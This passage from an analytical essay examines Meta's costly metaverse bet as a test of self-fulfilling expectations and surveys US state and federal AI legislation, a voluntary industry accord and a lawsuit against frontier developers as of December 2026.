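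Events elsewhere can also change beliefs. When another state passes a similar bill, people can no longer say that such bills never pass.

### The metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and bet on building the metaverse, an idea and a name it took from the cyberpunk novel *Snow Crash*. This is a good test of whether a powerful believer can bring about a future from fiction, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled one of the richest companies in the world and spent enormous sums on the project.

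Reality Labs, the division responsible, lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total losses to nearly $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). In the following quarter, it had revenue of $443 million and an operating loss of $4.1 billion, according to 杨's *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). That brings the total to about $92 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

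Those losses include spending on headsets and smart glasses, so they overstate the cost of the virtual world, the part of the plan that has shrunk the most. In March 2026 Meta decided to drop Horizon Worlds, its shared virtual world, from its headsets and keep it only on phones, then partly reversed the decision within days. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that by November the phone app had also begun to lose its feed of virtual worlds, at least for some users.

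Other companies fared no better. 无梦生 (2026) reports in *元宇宙之死* ("The Death of the Metaverse") that the social game Rec Room closed on 1 June 2026. More than 150 million people had used it over ten years, investors had valued it at $3.5 billion in 2021, and millions still logged in every month, but it had never made a profit. The price of an ordinary plot of virtual land in The Sandbox, another virtual world, fell from about $6,773 to $424. For a while, the expectation that prices would rise had been self-fulfilling, because people bought plots expecting others to pay more, and their buying pushed prices up. This ended when too few people wanted to use the land.

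As in MacKenzie's argument about the mistaken equation, acting on the expectation kept losing money, so it didn't last. 无梦生 blames headsets that people couldn't wear for long, worlds that didn't connect to one another, and demand that never formed. Money and belief could not make up for these problems.

Expectations may have more effect in other cases, though. From the 1990s the world's chip makers published joint roadmaps that assumed chips would keep improving at the pace of Moore's law, and suppliers planned their research to match. This probably helped to keep the pace going for years, because engineers could meet the targets and customers bought the chips. AI looks more like the chip industry than the metaverse, since customers are buying it. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost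 everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

The metaverse is also an imperfect test because Mark Zuckerberg took the idea for a product from *Snow Crash*, not the book's politics. Meta also had an ordinary business motive, since Apple and Google control the phones its apps run on, and owning the next device would free it from that control. When it announced its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) described its goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone", an idea from the singularity tradition rather than the cyberpunk fiction that inspired the company's name.

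### AI law in December 2026

Three American states have passed laws covering developers of the most advanced AI against the companies' wishes, so the expectation of company control has not been strong enough to make legislators give up.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier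 AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and legislators returned the next year with a lighter bill, SB 53, which became law. In the invented chamber, members who lose one bill expect the next to fail. California's legislators seem instead to have learned from the veto which bill could pass. However, the fines are small for companies of this size, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so these laws are not straightforward victories over the industry.

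The federal government has relied on agreement with the companies. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) adds that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can leave it. *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (Bloomberg, November 2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders that month that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Of the current arrangements, the accord comes closest to companies governing themselves with government approval.

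Congress has three major AI bills before it, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. None of the bills would take ownership of AI away from the companies.

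Some of the pressure on AI companies comes from their own forecasts. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). If a court granted even part of the halt, the industry's predictions about its own power would have helped to limit that power, an example of what MacKenzie calls counterperformativity.

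A member of Congress who looked only at federal politics might reasonably put the chance of a binding federal law below one in six and avoid all three proposals. The best reason to put the chance higher is that California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws of their own.
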